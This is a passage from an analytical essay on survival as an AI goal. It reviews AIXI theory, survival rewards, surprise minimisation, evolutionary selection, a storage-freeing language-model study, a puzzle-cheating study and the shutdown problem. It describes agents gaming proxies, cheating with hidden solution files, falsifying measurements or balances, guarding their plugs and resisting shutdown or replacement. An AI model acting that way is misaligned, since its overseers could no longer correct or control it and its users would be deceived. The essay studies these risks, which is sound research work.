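Suppose an agent can continue for ten more steps at a reward of 0.7 each, or die immediately. Continuing is worth 7 and dying is worth 0, so it continues. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −3, but dying is still worth 0 because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from, so the agent chooses to die. If both options had lasted ten steps, each would have lost 10 points and their order would have stayed the same.

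Martin and colleagues describe the shift as going from rewards between 0 and 1, where death is the worst possible outcome, to rewards between −1 and 0, where death is the best. Their proof that the agent seeks death assumes that all rewards are strictly negative, since an agent that could receive 0 at every step would have no reason to prefer death. A designer can prevent the reversal by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others. In the example, ten steps of death would then be worth −10, and the agent would again continue.

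A survival goal defined by percepts gives the agent a constant utility for each percept, and that constant determines whether the agent wants to live. An agent that gets 1 for every percept and 0 once dead wants to live. If the designer subtracts 1 from the utility of each percept, the agent gets 0 whether it lives or dies and no longer cares. If the designer subtracts 2, it seeks death. Even the simplest possible utility function therefore has to include a judgement that existing is better than not existing, and an error in the constant can remove or reverse that judgement.

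Martin and colleagues suggest using the reversal deliberately. A designer could give an AI negative rewards so that it would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers.

### Why surviving danger makes AIXI more confident

AIXI grows more confident that it is safe, whatever the true risk. Martin and colleagues explain this by comparing the true world with a safe twin, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but with probabilities that add up to 1. If the true world gives two percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the safe twin gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

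Every percept the agent receives was more probable in the safe twin than in the true world. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the true world, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

The more danger the agent survives, the faster its confidence in the twin grows. If the odds of the true world against the twin start even, they fall to about 0.12 to 1 after 20 steps at a 10% risk per step, or after three steps at a 50% risk.

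The comparison also explains why AIXI can stay cautious about dangers it has avoided. Martin and colleagues imagine a world with two actions, one always safe and the other a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience would be the same in the true world and the safe twin, which gives it no reason to favour the twin. It comes to believe that it is immortal only if it survives risks.

Someone outside the agent can have better evidence. If a laboratory ran 100 such agents separately, each with a 10% risk of death per step, about 12 would still be running after 20 steps. The laboratory would know that the others had died, while each survivor would have seen only its own unbroken sequence of percepts.

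### Whether missing probability means death

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability represents death. Some programs on AIXI's list stop producing output, which can be interpreted as a prediction that the agent's percepts will stop or as a failure to make a prediction. They say they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death.

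In Wyeth and Hutter's alternative interpretation, the missing probability represents ignorance. If an agent gives 0.6 to one of two possible percepts and 0.3 to the other, the remaining 0.1 could belong to either or be split between them, so the first percept's probability is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. The agent therefore has a set of possible probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter score each plan with a *Choquet integral*, which here gives the plan's expected utility under whichever distribution in the set makes it lowest.

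They describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 1 is worth

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1,$$

and always choosing action 2 is worth only

$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\dots\right)=\tfrac23.$$

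Wyeth and Hutter note that the pessimistic score for action 2 is higher than 2/3 because no possible reward in this environment is 0. They don't give the score, but it works out to 4/3. The lowest reward is 1, so even in the worst case the agent counts at least 1 for every step, for a total of 1. The chance of receiving 2 adds another 1/3. Action 2 is now the better choice, even though the only change is how the missing probability is interpreted.

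Under the same calculation, an agent that gets 1 for every percept no longer has a survival goal. If the missing probability means only that the agent doesn't know which percept comes next, every possible continuation is worth the same, so all plans tie, including any that would look suicidal under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss this goal, but the result follows from their definition.

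The two interpretations agree when rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation is then all zeros. The designer could restore the survival goal by adding a percept worth 0. But this would treat one kind of percept as equivalent to death, and the goal's original appeal was that any percept would count as success.

Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory, and concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They also explain that the death interpretation requires the utility function to assign a value to every history that can end, whether it ends after one step or a million.

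### Duration against probability

"Survive" doesn't specify how to value a longer life. Suppose an agent can choose between a 0.9 chance of running for 100 years and a 0.01 chance of running for a million years, and that it stops at once if the chosen plan fails. These numbers are invented. The expected durations are

$$0.9\times100=90\ \text{years}\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.01\times1{,}000{,}000=10{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

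An agent that maximises its expected running time takes the second option and will probably stop running immediately, while one that maximises its chance of running 50 years from now takes the first. The original proposal is consistent with either agent.

Discounting later years is a compromise, but the agent's choice then depends on the discount rate, which the idea of survival does not determine. At 1% per year, the agent takes the safer option. It takes the gamble only if the rate is less than about 0.011% per year.

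Without a discount, there may be no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent receives a single reward of $1-1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. To guarantee that a best plan exists, they require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference.

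A survival agent could face the same problem. Suppose a vault will keep the agent running for $2^t$ steps if it enters after waiting $t$ steps, but each step outside carries a 10% risk of death. If the agent plans to wait $t$ steps, its expected time in the vault is $0.9^t\times2^t=1.8^t$ steps, or about 357 for a planned wait of 10 steps and 643 for 11. Planning to wait longer always increases this expected time, but an agent that never enters can expect to survive only about 9 steps.

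### The chance of surviving forever

Zimmermann and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing a discount or a time limit. They call a state that the agent tries to avoid a *repellor*, and give each action a *liveness score*, the probability that the agent will avoid the repellor forever. In their framework, the agent and the world change state together in every cycle, so a survival agent could not increase its score by splitting time into more percepts.

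One illustration is the mathematician John Conway's game of the angel and the devil, played on an infinite grid. On each turn the angel jumps to a square within a fixed distance, and the devil then deletes a square. The devil wins if the angel has nowhere left to go, and the angel wins by moving forever. An angel that can move only one square per turn will lose to a good devil, but one that can move two can survive forever with the right strategy. The angel does not have to reach any particular square, so the game needs no deadline.

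Their other illustration comes from ruin theory, the mathematics of how insurance companies go bankrupt. A company starts with capital $u$ and receives premiums at a rate $c$. Claims arrive at random at an average rate $\mu$, and their average size is $1/\lambda$. In this model, the chance that the company ever runs out of money is

$$\psi(u)=\frac{\mu}{c\lambda}\,e^{(\mu/c-\lambda)u}.$$

With $u=1$, $c=0.2$, $\mu=0.5$ and $\lambda=5$, the chance of ruin is about 4%, so the liveness score is 96%. A company that started with no capital would score only 50%. The company can survive forever because it takes in 0.2 per unit of time and pays out 0.1 on average. Its reserves tend to grow, so the danger shrinks over time.

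Zimmermann and colleagues also simulated a company that could keep its capital in cash or invest it in the German stock market, using 302 months of market data from 1990 to 2015. The cash strategy did better at first but went bankrupt in month 273, while the stock strategy survived to the end. The company received 0.01 per month in premiums and paid out an average of 0.02 in claims, so without investment returns it was bound to fail eventually. A single simulation of about 25 years cannot establish that the stock strategy would last forever, but it shows how a plan that looks safer over a few years can be worse over a longer period.

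Liveness scores have a serious drawback for an agent that can never eliminate danger. If the annual risk of death never falls below some fixed level, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero. An agent with a 1% annual risk and one with a 50% annual risk would therefore both score zero. So would both options in the earlier choice between 100 years and a million years, since neither lasts forever.

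The score is positive only if the risk falls quickly enough. For example, if the risk started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 81%. An agent that maximised liveness would therefore accept great danger now for even a small chance of reaching a position where the risk kept shrinking.

A liveness score also requires an exact definition of the repellor. For the insurance company this is easy, because ruin means its capital falls below zero. For a program, the designer would have to choose from the definitions above, and under the loosest of them an idle loop with a permanent power supply would score perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend avoidance goals alongside positive goals, but do not claim that every agent should have them.

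## Experiments that use survival as the learning signal

To train an agent to survive, an experimenter has to turn survival into a signal that a learning program can use. Experimenters have used the agent's chance of living one more step, the predictability of its observations, the length of its life and the disk space it frees. For each signal, the important questions are what the agent actually received credit for and whether it could earn that credit without surviving.

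### A reward based on the chance of survival

In the 1950s W. Grey Walter described small robots that explored a room and recharged themselves at a charging station. Later researchers used reinforcement learning for similar problems, but Yoshida (2016) pointed out in *On Reward Function for Survival* that almost all of them designed their reward functions by hand, with no guarantee that the agent with the most reward would be the one most likely to survive.

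Yoshida started from a probability instead. Let $p(s_t)$ be the chance that an agent in state $s_t$ is still alive one step later. The chance of living through a whole sequence of states is the product of these probabilities. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, and taking the logarithm turns the product into one:

$$\log\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(s_t),\quad\text{so the reward is}\quad r_t=\log p(s_t)$$

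For example, an agent with a 0.9 chance of surviving one step and a 0.8 chance of surviving the next has a 0.72 chance of surviving both. Its rewards are −0.105 and −0.223, which add up to −0.329, the natural logarithm of 0.72.

Usually an agent cannot be sure which states its plan $\pi$ will lead to, so it has to average over the possibilities. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, which gives

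$$\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_t)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(s_t)\Big]$$

The left side is the logarithm of the true chance of survival, and the right side is what the agent maximises. Yoshida reaches this result through a longer derivation and describes the right side as a lower bound on the left.

Expected reward and the overall chance of survival can rank plans differently, although Yoshida gives no example. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5 chance of survival, while a second leads with equal probability to a state where the chance is 1 or a state where it is 0.1. The second plan has the better overall chance, 0.55, but its expected reward is −1.15, against −0.69 for the first. An agent with Yoshida's reward would therefore pick the first plan, which is more likely to kill it, so even a reward derived from survival is a slightly imperfect proxy for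 survival.

### The battery, the food and the poison

Yoshida tested the reward in a three-by-three grid. The agent could move in four directions or eat. Its battery ranged from 0 to 100 and lost one point per step. The grid contained one food object, which added five points to the battery, and one poison object, which halved the agent's chance of surviving. The agent could see where both objects were but had to learn which was which. It received no positive reward for eating.

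Apart from the poison, the chance of surviving a step depended only on the battery level $E$:

$$f(E)=\exp\left(-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}\right)$$

The agent was completely safe at a battery level of 60. It had about a 90% chance of surviving the step at 50, and only about 20% at 20. In tests after training, it lived much longer than an agent that acted at random, which could not last more than 25 steps. The trained agent's battery level at death was close to 60 on average, and the median number of poisonous objects it ate was zero.

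These results show that the reward can teach an agent to regulate its battery. But Yoshida assumed that the survival probability was already available to the agent's body or learning program, and the designer supplied the formula for it. Under this formula, a full battery is as deadly as one at 20, because both are 40 points from the ideal. The agent learned to avoid a full battery because the formula penalised it, and would have done so even if a full battery had been harmless. Yoshida suggests that evolution might supply the probability for an animal.

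The experiment did not test wireheading, because the agent had no way to alter its battery reading. Yoshida notes that the derivation also works if the survival probability depends on what the agent observes instead of the true state. In that version, an agent that could hold its battery reading at 60 would earn the maximum reward until its battery ran out.

Every reward in this scheme is zero or negative, which can make an agent seek death, according to Martin and colleagues' theorem. Yoshida does not discuss this. The derivation avoids the problem by adding up rewards over a fixed number of steps, but in the experiment an episode ended when the agent died. Dying still seems to have been worse for the agent than staying alive, since it lost at most 0.025 per step within five points of the ideal level, but 0.69 for eating poison and 1.6 per step with its battery at 20.

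### Surprise and the dark room

An experimenter who doesn't know the survival probability could reward the agent for avoiding surprise, which information theory defines as the negative logarithm of an observation's probability. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle describes living things as systems that keep their surprise low. For example, a body temperature of 30 °C is improbable for a human, and a person who avoids such improbable states will tend to stay alive.

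However, low surprise is only a proxy for survival. A dark, silent room is extremely predictable, but someone who never left it would starve. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, describe moving to such a place as a way to "hack" the minimisation of prediction error. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box for much the same reason, but observations in the dark room are accurate, so staying there is a proxy failure without wireheading.

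The usual reply is that the dark room would surprise the creature inside it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the average surprise of an agent's states, $H[S]$, from their average surprise under the agent's own model, $H[S\mid m]$. Natural selection can build beliefs into that model, including an aversion to dehydration. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human does not expect to spend long periods in a dark room, though a bat might.

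Suppose an animal's model predicts that it will be fed 95% of the time. Being fed then has a surprise of 0.05 and being hungry a surprise of 3.0, so a long stay in the room, where it would go hungry, would be very surprising. But if the animal learned from its time there, it would come to expect hunger and stop being surprised by it. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, respond that some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, which roughly means that the animal gives them a lot of weight.

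Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply instead that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will explore, and so will leave the dark room. Sun and Firestone doubt that this explains everything people do, since they also dance, read poetry and ride rollercoasters for the thrill. That matters for a theory of the human mind, but a survival agent doesn't need to enjoy these activities.

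A bigger problem for a survival agent is where its built-in expectations come from. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe the reply they are answering as giving agents a bias toward "optimism", in which they predict full bellies and then act to make the prediction true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic", because it would expect to be in one. The built-in expectations determine which of these agents a designer gets. They play the same role as Yoshida's battery formula, and if the designer got them wrong, the agent would work hard to stay in the wrong state.

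### Agents that learned to lose quickly

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested surprise minimisation with no built-in expectations. In each episode their agent keeps a running estimate, $p_\theta$, of how probable each state is, based on the states it has met so far. Its reward for reaching a new state is

$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

Yoshida's reward and this reward are both logarithms of probabilities. Yoshida's uses the probability of surviving, given the state, while this reward uses the probability of the state, given the agent's recent experience, and has no term for survival.

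In the video game Tetris, falling pieces pile up and the player clears them by completing rows. The estimate records how often each square of the board has held a block. If a square has been empty 90% of the time, the agent's penalty is 0.11 for finding it empty and 2.30 for finding it full. Clearing rows regularly keeps the board looking much the same, which keeps the penalties low.

Berseth and colleagues expected minimising surprise to work in unstable environments, where things keep changing unless the agent prevents it. To check that their tasks were unstable, they compared the entropy (average surprise) of the states different agents reached. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent's entropy was 11.9 lower than a random agent's. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it was 7.3 and 43.1 lower. A novelty-seeking agent's entropy was within about 1.5 of the random agent's in all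 three tasks, because the environment was already full of novelty. In the Atari game Berzerk, minimising surprise lowered entropy by only 2.9, which was within the margin of error.

The agents learned useful skills in the unstable tasks. After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played without dying, matching an agent trained directly to avoid death. The Doom agents learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent did not explore enough to find the safe room until it was given a bonus for exploring. It then learned to accept more surprise early on to reach the room and have much less later.

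According to the appendix of Berseth and colleagues' paper, the Doom agents at first learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because that returned them to a similar starting state. In Tetris, agents could get low entropy by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower until they lost. The researchers had to turn on "god mode" in Doom, which makes the player invulnerable, and change Tetris so that losing cleared the board without ending the episode.

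The agent was supposed to preserve itself but learned to die early, so optimizing the proxy clearly did not lead to survival. The Tetris rewards, like Yoshida's, are never positive, which may also have encouraged the agent to end the episode, though Berseth and colleagues do not mention this.

The changes also affect how the successes should be interpreted. The Doom agents could not die during training, so they learned to dodge fireballs because being hit was unpredictable, not because it could kill them. The humanoid results are less open to this objection. When Berseth and colleagues used fixed-length episodes in the humanoid tasks, the agents still learned to fall less often on the cliff and on a pedestal, though they had difficulty with the treadmill.

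No task let the agents interfere with their own observations. An agent that could cover its own camera could get the constant input of a dark room without moving. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of what an agent observes strongly affects its behaviour.

### Selection by length of life

An experimenter can also omit the reward and let the agents that live longest leave the most copies. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, placed small neural networks in a row of cells. At every time step, each network had some chance of copying itself, with random mutations, into a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty, so networks that lived longer had more opportunities to reproduce. When a network died, its cell became empty.

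In one task, a network died if it let a pole on a moving cart tip too far. The first 200 networks lived for about 100 steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that could balance the pole indefinitely, and its descendants soon filled all 32 cells.

Survival was not a proxy here, because the length of a network's life directly determined how often it could reproduce. A network could not have gained anything by misreporting how long it had lived. Schmidgall and Hays did, however, have to decide what counted as death in each game, and the networks exploited those decisions:

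- In Pong, a network died when it let the ball past. The surviving population found a position for its paddle from which the computer opponent would return the ball to exactly the same place forever.
- In Space Invaders, the game ended when the player destroyed the last alien. The networks learned to destroy all but one and then dodge its shots.
- In one version of Boxing, a network died if its opponent took the lead, but the match also ended if either boxer reached 100 points. Early networks won quickly, and their successors learned to score only when necessary and let the clock run out.

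The networks actually survived, so these results are not wireheading. But the networks became worse at finishing the games, because finishing a game ended their survival. Selection therefore favoured networks that would have disappointed a designer who wanted good players.

Schmidgall and Hays report fewer problems when a network had to earn energy by doing a task. A simulated cheetah that gained energy only by moving forward learned to run about as well as one trained with an ordinary reward. But a robot arm that had to touch a series of targets learned to spin rapidly in circles, sweeping over every possible target, until the experimenters made movement use up energy.

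### Disk space as the measure of survival

In a January 2026 paper, Dodgson and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models and made the much stronger claim that selection by survival makes "proxy optimisation impossible". They argue that a strategy that exploits the signal without helping the system persist will use up the resource its future depends on, and so will die out.

That resource was storage space, which a system can use for copies of itself or its training data. Dodgson and colleagues placed Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open language model, in a simulated network of computers and gave it the goal of freeing space for future backups. In each run, the model wrote code to explore the network, listed possible strategies and wrote code to carry one out. If the code failed, the model saw the error message and had up to three attempts to fix the code. Only runs that produced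 a net gain in space counted as successful and went into the training data.

After every 4,500 rows of data, the researchers fine-tuned the original model again, adding 500 rows of older programming material to limit forgetting. They repeated this until they had three lineages, named Terese, Miri and Katalin, with 13 versions each. All three followed the same procedure up to version 5. After that, Terese trained on all earlier datasets, Miri on the three most recent and Katalin on the three best. The paper defines "best" inconsistently, sometimes as the share of code that ran and sometimes as the space freed.

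The table gives the average share of total space that selected versions freed in separate tests, each consisting of three sets of 100 runs.

| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 5 | Version 11 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 3.1% | 10.9% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| Miri | 3.4% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | 4.3% | 4.6% | 8.9% | 10.5% | 5.7% |

The improvement in Terese is well outside the margin of error, and it carried over to a Windows-based system, where version 13 freed 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the untrained model. But more than half of the gain in Terese came from the first round of training.

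Dodgson and colleagues regard Miri as the breakthrough because it improved without an ever-growing store of data, and they take this as evidence that such improvement could continue indefinitely. In the separate tests, Miri reached 8.7% by version 8, and its later rise to 9.0% is well within the margin of error. But in the longer runs that produced the training data, Miri continued to improve, from 8.9% in version 8 to 12.0% in version 13.

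Katalin's results fell by almost half between versions 11 and 12 and did not recover. Dodgson and colleagues attribute this to training data that combined peak performances from different periods, which pulled the model towards incompatible strategies. But Katalin's version 12 trained on datasets 8, 10 and 11, while Miri's rule would have chosen 9, 10 and 11. Replacing one dataset seems a small change to explain such a large drop. Version 13 trained on the same three datasets as version 12, so its poor result looks more like a repeat of version 12's failure than a further decline.

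Each rule also had only one lineage. By version 2, when all three lineages had received the same treatment, Terese was already freeing almost four times as much space as Miri. Chance differences of that size make it hard to attribute what happened later to the training rules.

### Why the models' first attempts stopped working

Although the models improved, later versions were less likely to write code that worked the first time. During data collection, Terese's first-attempt success rate rose from 11% to 55% by version 3, then fell to zero by version 6 and stayed there. Katalin's rate was also zero from version 6 onwards. However, the share of all Terese's code that ran successfully rose from 21% in version 1 to 85% in version 13.

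The models could still program. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the untrained model solved 77.6% on its first attempt and Terese's version 13 solved 75.6%. Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to write failing code deliberately, because the error messages gave them information and the correction attempts extra chances to explore.

The way the system assigned credit suggests a simpler explanation. When a run succeeded, every prompt and response in it received the same credit, including code that had failed. If a model wrote a faulty program, corrected it and then freed some space, the next version trained on the faulty program as an example of success. Training therefore did not discourage failures that the model recovered from.

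Equal credit explains why failed first attempts could persist, but does not fully explain the fall to zero. Runs with failures may have freed more space, as Dodgson and colleagues believe, or each version may have copied and strengthened a recurring mistake that was easy to repair. An exact zero over thousands of rows looks more like a fixed habit of this kind than a decision to experiment.

Other results also count against a deliberate strategy. Miri improved even though its first-attempt success rate never settled at zero and was still 12% in version 12. Katalin's rate stayed at zero both when it was performing well and after its collapse. In the separate tests, Terese's rate was above zero from version 7 to version 12, reaching 35% in version 11. Training another lineage on the same successful runs with the failed code removed would help distinguish between the explanations, but the paper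 reports no such comparison.

### Whether freed storage can fail as a proxy

Under the equal-credit rule, an unhelpful step could earn credit. The larger problem is that storage space is only a proxy for survival. More space might help a program keep copies of itself, but none of these models needed it to keep running. The researchers supplied the computers and trained each new version. Katalin's version 12 freed far less space than its predecessor, but they still trained a successor.

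Selection therefore acted on records of what the models had done, and the models were never at risk. If a model freed no space, the only consequence was that the run did not enter the training data, whereas a network that died in Schmidgall and Hays's experiment could leave no more copies.

The difference between being stored and surviving was clearest when a model damaged its surroundings. If its exploration left the simulated network unusable, the researchers generated a new one and the process continued. A program that wrecked the only computers it could run on would not survive, but these models could wreck their simulated network without a comparable loss. The argument that harmful strategies eliminate themselves assumes that the system bears their consequences, and here the researchers removed those consequences.

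The system relied on a measurement of available space, so a program that falsified the measurement would have earned the same credit as one that freed space. The paper shows that the models learned to increase the number the researchers used to select training data. It reports no test for falsified measurements, so it does not establish that wireheading was impossible.

The paper has no section on limitations, but Dodgson and colleagues concede important ones later in the text. Selection depends only on whether a strategy works in the current environment, so it cannot distinguish a robust strategy from one that exploits temporary conditions. At the end, they describe the work as a baseline for a system that would update continuously and choose when to explore. They also plan to use a more complex environment to test whether the agent can adapt when its surroundings change. They maintain that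 their approach removes the distinction between training and deployment, even though this version trained in separate batches on simulated networks.

### Telling a model that its existence depends on winning

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether a threat to a model's existence changes how often it cheats on a task. They gave five language models Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. Each puzzle had two planted opportunities to cheat: a hidden file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code. Software recorded whether a model used either one.

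The instructions applied three levels of pressure. The lowest only told the model to win. The second promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and asked for quick wins. The third, "existential" level added that the model's existence depended on winning and that another model would replace it if it lost or played too slowly.

Roth and colleagues report that the rate of cheating changed only marginally across the three threat levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under higher pressure, which they call counterintuitive and do not explain. Each model played each puzzle ten times at each level, for a total of 30 games per model per level. If the true rate of cheating were 30%, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

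The experiment also tested the effect of a threat in the prompt rather than a survival goal. The models had not learned to value their own continuation, and a sentence in a prompt does not necessarily make them value it. They may not have believed the threat, or may have treated it as more encouragement to win. Other changes had clearer effects. Most models cheated more as the puzzles became harder, and all five cheated less when the instructions explicitly forbade it, though none stopped completely.

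## Whether a survival goal is useful or safe

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to read X-rays but gives it only the goal of keeping its own process running. The agent gains 1 unit of utility for each hour it runs and none for reading an X-ray correctly, so it will leave an X-ray unread if reading it uses even a little battery power. The survival goal narrows the gap between the agent's indicator and its goal, but only by leaving out the task the hospital wanted done.

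A defender could answer that an agent has to keep running to be useful, so a survival goal only makes explicit what every useful agent needs. According to a well-known argument, most agents will protect themselves anyway, but as a means to their other goals rather than as a goal in itself.

### How other goals lead to self-protection

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is self-protection, which Omohundro (2009) illustrates in *AGI-08 Talk* with a chess robot. The robot plays no more chess once someone has switched it off, so any action that lets this happen has very low value by the robot's own standard, even if it fears nothing.

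Suppose the robot expects to win ten games a day for 100 days, and there is a 50% chance its owner will unplug it this morning. It can expect 500 wins if it does nothing and 990 if it spends the first day guarding the plug.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extends the reasoning to storing data in several places, making copies, and acquiring money and computing power. He adds that the robot's utility function gives no negative weight to murder, so a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it would be in danger. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) mentions exceptions to the argument, such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, but he thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems.

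Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the fact that survival would help an agent is not enough to show that it will resist shutdown. An agent may have several goals, and staying on may serve one while harming another. For example, a chess robot that also cared about its owner's wishes might let the owner unplug it. An urgent request to stop should also make the agent think it more likely that carrying on will end badly.

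Thorstad disputes the claim that it would be hard to build competent agents that accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. Both of his replies depend on the agent caring about something besides its own survival, which a pure survival agent does not.

### What changes when survival is the final goal

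Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines the two kinds of agent by how they choose a plan $\pi$:

$$\pi_{\text{terminal}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\Big]\qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{instrumental}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]$ is 1 if the agent exists at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $r_t$ is the reward from some other goal, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. In the expression on the right, survival matters only while there is still reward to collect.

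An agent whose task is to translate a book therefore loses little if it is shut down after finishing. It might want to keep running to check its work, but if it is 99.9% sure the translation is correct, even a small charge for electricity would outweigh the benefit of another check. The survival agent never reaches this point, because nothing it achieves completes its goal and, apart from the discount, its millionth step is worth as much as its first.

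The two agents also respond differently to being replaced. If a chess robot wants its owner's team to win and expects to win 60% of its games, it should step aside for a program that will win 80%. A survival agent places no value on the replacement, however well it plays. It also has less reason to heed its operators' warning that it is about to cause a disaster, because the disaster matters to it only if it would be destroyed too. It does learn from the warning who wants to switch it off.

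A survival goal also sets no natural limit on the resources an agent seeks. With a constant annual risk of death, an agent's expected lifespan in years is roughly 1 divided by that risk. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% adds about 100 years, and cutting it again to 0.25% adds another 200. Discounting shrinks these gains, but more protection is still always better than less. A survival agent can therefore always use another spare generator, unlike a translator, which benefits from spares only up to a point.

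*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) expects self-preservation to arise mainly as an instrumental goal, and warns that a general AI agent with this goal may be especially dangerous. It also considers that people might give an AI this goal on purpose. Some might be happy to see AI replace humanity, while others might simply want to interact with something more human-like, an innocent motive similar to that of the 2010 proposal.

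The harm a survival agent could do depends on its abilities. A program that can only dim its screen to save power is harmless. A more capable agent might still cooperate with people who could easily destroy it, since fighting them would be dangerous. Systems may even agree to change their goals to avoid being shut down, as Omohundro notes, so the designer has some leverage over them.

### Making the agent earn its computing time

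If people control the agent's electricity, they can require work in exchange for it. The agent would then read X-rays to serve its final goal, just as the chess robot guards its plug to serve its own. This is the best reply to the charge that a survival goal is useless, because it doesn't require changing the goal.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite, an AI whose single final goal is to be shut down. People would put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI had completed its tasks. Both schemes get useful work from an agent by controlling whether it can reach a simple goal. If a shutdown-seeking agent found a way to reach its goal without doing the work, it would normally stop running, although it might first do harm if that was the quickest way to make people switch it off. A survival agent that got around its controls would keep running without needing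 anyone's approval.

An invented example shows a second difficulty. A translation agent rents its computer for 12 credits a day and earns 1 credit for each translation that a customer approves. The customers cannot read the original language. The agent can translate carefully, or it can write fluent text with errors that few customers will notice.

| Method | Time per translation | Approved | Credits in an 8-hour day |
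|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 minutes | 95% | 15.2 |
| Fluent but unreliable | 10 minutes | 80% | 38.4 |

Both methods cover the rent, but the second leaves a surplus of 26.4 credits a day that the agent can spend on backups or save, so a survival agent will choose the second. Approval has then become a proxy for good service, much as freed disk space was a proxy for survival in Dodgson and colleagues' storage-seeking system.

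Economists have studied this problem in human workplaces. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that, when an agent has several tasks, strongly rewarding one measurable task can draw effort away from the others. Here customers can measure fluency but not accuracy, so the agent may neglect accuracy.

Payment also brings back the motive to tamper. An agent that fakes its battery gauge still runs out of power, but if the data centre supplies power to any account with a positive balance, faking the balance keeps the agent running. The agent would meet its goal without deceiving itself, while its customers would get nothing. Making survival depend on a record of service therefore gives the agent a reason to corrupt the record, which is close to the problem that the survival goal was supposed to avoid.

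Letting the agent save credits also causes problems. After a year of fluent but unreliable work, it would have enough credits for more than two years' rent and could stop translating. The designer could make credits expire each night, but the agent would then have more to gain from finding another source of power.

*AI Systems Have No Hunger* is a Hugging Face forum post about what would happen if AI agents' survival were at stake. One commenter replied that the size of such a simulation is the easier part, and that the hardest part would be creating an institution that is difficult to game when the agents can coordinate and optimise around its scoring rule. This is only a forum opinion, but the translation example supports it, even though that example has only one agent.

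Better scoring would help. The customers could hire bilingual reviewers, and for some tasks a computer can check the result exactly, such as the prime factors of a large number. But someone who can score the work that well could reward the agent for it directly. Making the agent's survival depend on the score doesn't make the score more accurate, and it gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown that it might not otherwise have.

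### Surviving until a set date

The designer could also limit the goal by counting survival only until a set date, such as 31 December. The agent would then gain nothing from running into January and would need fewer resources. At a constant 1% annual risk of death, an agent with a one-year goal expects to lose only about two days of that year. Perfect protection would therefore gain it at most those two days, but could gain it centuries if the goal had no end date.

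The agent has no other goal to weigh against those two days, so it would still take the protection, however much that harmed others. Until the date arrives, it is no more useful than before and has the same reason to avoid being switched off. After the date passes, it becomes indifferent but does not necessarily stop, and any copies or defences it has built may stay in place. The date also has to come from a clock, and if the goal is to run "until the clock reads midnight", the agent could extend its time by stopping the clock.

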